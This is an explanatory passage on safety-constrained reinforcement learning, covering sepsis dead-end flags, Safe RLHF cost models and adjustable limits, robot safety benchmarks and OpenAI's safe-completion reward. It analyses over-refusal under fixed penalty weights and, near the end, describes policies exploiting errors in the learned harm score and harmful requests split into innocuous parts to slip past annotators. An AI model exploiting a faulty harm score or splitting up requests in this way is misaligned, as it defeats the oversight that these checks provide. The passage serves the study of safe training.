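Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that averaging over all of a treatment's possible outcomes can make it look safer than it is. Their method estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment, then scores the treatment by the average of the worst fraction α of those outcomes. Training also includes a penalty that lowers the estimated values of treatments that are uncommon in the records.

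They tested this on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer database, of whom 836 died. They compared methods using the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises the trade-off between catching deaths and raising false alarms across all thresholds. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

| | Average outcome | Worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.66 | 0.77 |
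| With the penalty | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The "20%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 0.66 to 0.79. Either change alone produces most of this improvement.

The gain probably comes from networks that estimate the risk of death more accurately, not from the focus on bad outcomes. Without discounting, each patient's outcome is either −1 or 0, so the probability of death determines the whole distribution. With α = 0.1, a 5 per cent risk of death gives a score of −0.5, and any risk of 10 per cent or more gives −1. Exact scores would therefore rank patients in the same order as the plain risk does, except that all patients with a risk of 10 per cent or more would be tied.

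Killian and colleagues also report warnings 10 hours earlier on average. They measured this with fixed thresholds, which a more pessimistic score crosses sooner. Flags came earlier by about as much for survivors as for patients who died, so some of the extra warning time is earlier false alarms.

Ordinary prediction may do the same job at least as well. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists a standard model that predicted deaths from sepsis with an AUC of 0.94 on 3,535 patients from MIMIC-IV. The patients and the timing of the predictions may differ too much to compare the two approaches directly, but a hospital that only wanted an alarm would need to see such a comparison.

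### No trial so far

Neither study tested whether flags change what doctors do or how patients fare. Fatemi and colleagues did not check their results at a second hospital or ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims. Microsoft says the method is not for clinical use. It also suggests that reducing sepsis deaths could save tens of thousands of people, but flags would contribute only if doctors acted on them and the alternative treatments were better.

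Searches found no 2025 or 2026 evaluation of either method, though one may exist. Related work still relies on old records. For example, *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses records of 19,418 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and the same kind of 25-option treatment grid.

A trial could show the flags to doctors for a random half of patients and compare deaths. If the flags lowered the death rate from 9.6 to 8.6 per cent, the trial would need about 13,000 patients in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would show only whether the whole system helped. To learn whether one flagged treatment was harmful, researchers would have to randomise that treatment among patients for whom doctors were unsure whether to use it.

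## Language models trained with a separate harm score

A hospital record shows damage directly, since whether a patient died doesn't depend on the judgment of whoever writes the record. No sensor detects harm when a language model tells someone how to steal a car, so a person has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. Because people can't read every answer a model writes during training, a second network learns to predict their decisions, and its predictions serve as the damage signal.

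The usual starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, people say which they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The language model then learns, by reinforcement learning, to write answers that score well. A penalty keeps it from changing too much from the original model.

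In ordinary RLHF, a single preference covers both how much an answer helps and how much harm it could do. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected the two judgments separately and treated harm as a constraint.

### Two judgments for each answer

The annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. The annotators then compared answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Suppose someone asks how to become a serial killer, and one answer is a refusal while another is a well-organised plan. The annotator ranks the plan higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness, without having to weigh the two criteria against each other.

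Annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. Even the higher figures are low for something that will act as a damage sensor.

The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model. The harm judgments train a cost model, which gives each answer y a number C(y). It learns from both kinds of label, using the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to turn numbers into probabilities:

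- the probability that y is more harmful than y′ is σ( C(y) − C(y′) )
- the probability that y is unsafe is σ( C(y) )

An answer with a cost of 2 is unsafe with probability 0.88, and one with a cost of −2 with probability 0.12.

The comparisons alone could not support a limit, because they depend only on differences between costs, and adding 5 to every cost would leave them unchanged. The safe/unsafe labels set the zero point, and the comparisons add information about how bad an answer is. When Dai and colleagues used only a safety classifier's output as the cost, training reduced harm much less than it did with both labels and comparisons.

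The model receives a harm score once, at the end of the answer, much as a patient's outcome appears at the end of the record. Unlike the hospital learner, a language model can experiment. The harmful answers it tries during training go to the scoring networks and some annotators, but not to the public.

### A weight or a limit

Dai and colleagues first state a strict goal, which is to maximise reward while keeping the cost of every answer to every prompt at or below zero. They say that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, and they replace it with a limit on the average:

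maximise E[ R(y) ] subject to E[ C(y) ] ≤ 0

The averages are over prompts as well as answers. An almost-sure constraint has become an expected-cost constraint.

Here are invented scores for two prompts:

| Prompt | Answer | Reward R | Cost C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I steal a car? | Instructions | 4 | 2 |
| How do I steal a car? | Refusal | 1 | −4 |
| How do car locks work? | Explanation | 4 | −2 |
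| How do car locks work? | Refusal | 1 | −6 |

With a fixed weight ν, the learner maximises R − νC. On the first prompt, at ν = 0.1, the instructions score 3.8 and the refusal 1.4, so the model helps the thief. At ν = 1, the refusal scores 5 and the instructions 2, so the model refuses. But it also refuses the harmless question, where the refusal scores 7 and the answer 6, because a fixed weight keeps rewarding a lower C even when the answer is already safe. Only a weight between 0.5 and 0.75 gives the right response to both prompts.

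Now suppose software adjusts the weight λ, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. If the two prompts are equally common and λ starts at 1, the model refuses both, the average cost is −5, and λ falls. Below 0.75 the model explains the locks, which brings the average to −3, and λ keeps falling. Below 0.5 the model also gives the thief instructions. The harmless answer's negative cost offsets the harmful answer's positive cost, so the average is exactly 0, which meets the limit, and λ stops falling.

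A limit of −3 fixes this example because λ then stops falling as soon as the model explains the locks, while the model still refuses the thief. If λ starts at 0.1 instead, it rises until the model refuses the thief and then stops, with the model giving the same two answers. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two.

However, the right limit depends on the mix of prompts. If only one prompt in ten comes from a thief, a model that refuses the thief and explains the locks to everyone else averages −2.2. To reach −3, it has to refuse some harmless questions as well. The limit is also harder to set than an acceptable collision rate for a car, because an average of −3 on a learned scale has no plain meaning.

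### Three rounds in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They trained it in three rounds. In each round they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the chatbot. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current chatbot to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

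On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. When people compared the two models' answers directly, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means beating Alpaca about 89 and 80 per cent of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268. The researchers wrote some of the evaluation prompts themselves and held out others from their own red-teaming, so the 2.45 per cent rate may not hold for prompts from other sources.

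Two comparisons tested the separate signal. In the first, annotators labeled the first round's answers with a single overall preference, and ordinary RLHF used these labels. Helpfulness improved noticeably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels.

The second comparison kept both scores but fixed the weight at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, the two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjusted weight. This is good evidence that adjusting the weight avoids a search for a good fixed one, but weaker evidence that a changing weight is better in itself, because a fixed weight between the ones tested might have done as well. In the car example, a range of fixed weights works, but none of these seven falls inside it.

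### Testing the average before release

Training towards a limit doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test. They train the model against a stricter limit, which includes a margin for sampling error, then measure its costs on prompts they held back. The method releases the model only if

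average cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m

is at or below the limit, where m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the chance δ of a mistake that the designer accepts. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.10. If the limit is 0, a model passes with a measured average harm score of −0.2 but fails with −0.05. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method has at most a δ probability of releasing a model whose true average is above the limit. They assume that the sample average follows a normal distribution and that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

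Like any limit on an average, this one lets a model pass even if some of its answers are seriously harmful.

A cost of 0 also means less here than in *Safe RLHF*. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, using what they describe as the standard objective. Comparisons don't fix where zero falls, so no human judgment ties a cost of 0 to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

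In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the method never released a model that broke the limit. Every candidate passed, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting a bad one. In a separate comparison on 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the method's answers less harmful than those of *Safe RLHF* on 46 per cent of prompts and more harmful on 29 per cent. It rated them more helpful on 55 per cent and less helpful on 30 per cent.

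*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a user's interactions with a model as a continuing sequence, whereas Dai and colleagues considered one answer at a time. Its method does not fit a reward model, and the paper proves that the method converges to the best policy for the constrained problem. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires that, with high probability, every policy run during training satisfies the harm constraints. This would matter if the feedback came from real users, because they would see the outputs the model tries during training.

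*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. Ji and colleagues report that it raised safety by 34.2 per cent and helpfulness by 34.3 per cent. They also tried a guard model, which filters answers and has the original model write new ones. Five rounds of this raised the original model's safety by 40.9 per cent on average, so checking answers during use can contribute as much to safety as training does.

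### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. It can cause physical harm, and the reward for finishing a task measures little of that harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked simulated runs for violations such as excessive force or knocking over nearby objects. Fifteen policies that completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks had violations in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. In a simulated kitchen, policies broke at least one safety rule in 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs.

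In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provoke unsafe behaviour in such models and then apply constrained reinforcement learning. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, this reduced the cost of violations by 83.58 per cent and improved task performance by 3.85 per cent.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) retested that method against their own, which trains a distance critic like the ones described earlier. Training uses only the task reward where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only the safety score elsewhere. In the table, "success" is the share of 200 simulated runs in which the robot reached its goal without a violation, and "cost" is the average total per run.

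| Task | No constraint: success | No constraint: cost | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: success | ShieldVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car | 8% | 45.7 | 22% | 2.66 | 32% | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot in a room | 30% | 22.2 | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Household robot, going to a place | 45% | 13.2 | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 15% | 14.1 | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
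| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 10% | 45.0 | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.50 |

The constraint lowered the harm score on every task, but by widely varying amounts. SafeVLA cut it by 86 per cent when the household robot only had to travel and by 36 per cent when it had to fetch something. ShieldVLA did better on every task, though its average reduction relative to SafeVLA is about 47 per cent in this table, below the 57 per cent that Tayal and Nambi report. Even with ShieldVLA, the robots failed or did some damage in 32 to 68 per cent of runs.

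Here too, a separate model supplies the harm score. This vision-language model rates each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it. The software calibrates the ratings with one yes/no label per run, which records whether the run included an unsafe event. Every image in the run gets that label, including images taken long before the event.

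Tayal and Nambi also replaced these ratings with a yes/no collision signal and kept everything else the same. The wheeled robot's cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80, but its success rate fell from 54 to 31 per cent. The arm's cost and success rate also fell. The fetching robot succeeded more often with the collision signal (60 against 49 per cent), but at a higher cost. So a graded score sometimes lets the robot get more done, but it doesn't always reduce damage. When the same critic was used as a penalty everywhere, the wheeled robot had 33 per cent success and a cost of 7.80, so its gain came from restricting safety training to dangerous situations.

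With robots, damage during training becomes a problem again. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that unsafe exploration has physical consequences, unlike text generation. To avoid these, *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a learned video model that predicts both progress and the risk of collision. *VLSA* (2025) objects that training like SafeVLA's makes safety a soft objective, and proposes explicit constraints that act while the robot is running, much like the filters described earlier.

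### One reward for helpfulness and safety

OpenAI took another route with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores:

r = h × s

Helpfulness h and safety s both lie between 0 and 1. An answer that severely violates the written safety policy has s = 0, a fully compliant answer has s = 1, and answers with minor or borderline violations fall in between. There is no limit on average harm and no multiplier to adjust.

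Yuan and colleagues mainly object to refusal training, where a model learns to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details in response to a neutrally worded question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. They conclude that training should be based on the answer rather than on a guess about the user's intent. The model can then give general information on a sensitive topic while leaving out dangerous details.

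Multiplication has an advantage over a limit on the average because it applies to each answer separately. If instructions for stealing a car have s = 0, their reward is zero, however many harmless answers the model gives to other people. Since h can't exceed 1, extra helpfulness can't outweigh a severe violation either.

But a useless refusal with h = 0 also gets a reward of 0, so the product alone does not favor it over the instructions. Yuan and colleagues therefore count indirect help toward h, such as explaining the refusal or suggesting a lawful alternative. If a refusal that tells a locked-out driver how to find a locksmith has h = 0.5, it gets a reward of 0.5, while the instructions still get 0.

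Multiplying the two scores also allows greater helpfulness to make up for a minor violation. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 earns 0.63, more than a fully compliant answer with h = 0.6. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but this reward doesn't enforce strict adherence when violations are minor.

One experiment compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training improved safety on prompts that could serve either good or bad purposes, and kept it about the same on others. On malicious prompts, the newly trained model's safe answers were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale. In a separate test with 2,000 prompts, human reviewers judged 90 per cent of its answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained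 model. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent.

GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder than o3's. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safety training may explain only part of the gap.

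None of these experiments includes a constrained method like *Safe RLHF*. The new training also changed the example answers that the model learned from before reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. They do show that a company can judge safety and helpfulness separately, combine the judgments in one reward, and get good results. Both this approach and constrained methods depend on an accurate harm score.

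### When the harm score is wrong

The proofs for the barrier table assume that D is correct, but a learned cost model is often wrong. Dai and colleagues' model correctly classified 96 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, and about 85 per cent in the next two rounds, after the researchers had added harder prompts.

Training can give these errors an effect out of proportion to their number. As with the safety critics, the more often the language model tries harmful answers, the more likely it is to find one that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. If that answer is also very helpful, it gets a high reward and a low cost score, so training makes it more common. The average cost then looks acceptable while actual harm rises. Chittepu and colleagues' test can't detect this, because it measures harm with the same cost model.

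One benefit of training in rounds is that people can label new answers and catch what the network missed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) goes further and retunes the cost model as the policy changes, to keep its standard of safety consistent. But the new labels cover only the answers that people read, and annotators disagree about a third of the time.

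A harm score that perfectly matched the annotators' judgment would still not measure actual damage, because annotators see only text and have to guess what someone might do with it. If a user asks for a dangerous procedure in five parts, each harmless on its own, an annotator who sees one part at a time will correctly mark it as safe. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single exchanges among the limits of their method.

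A learner in the maze receives D = 1 on the step that causes a collision. If someone uses a chatbot's answer to hurt another person a month later, the answer is not marked D = 1. The record still lists it as safe, and the next cost model will learn from that label.
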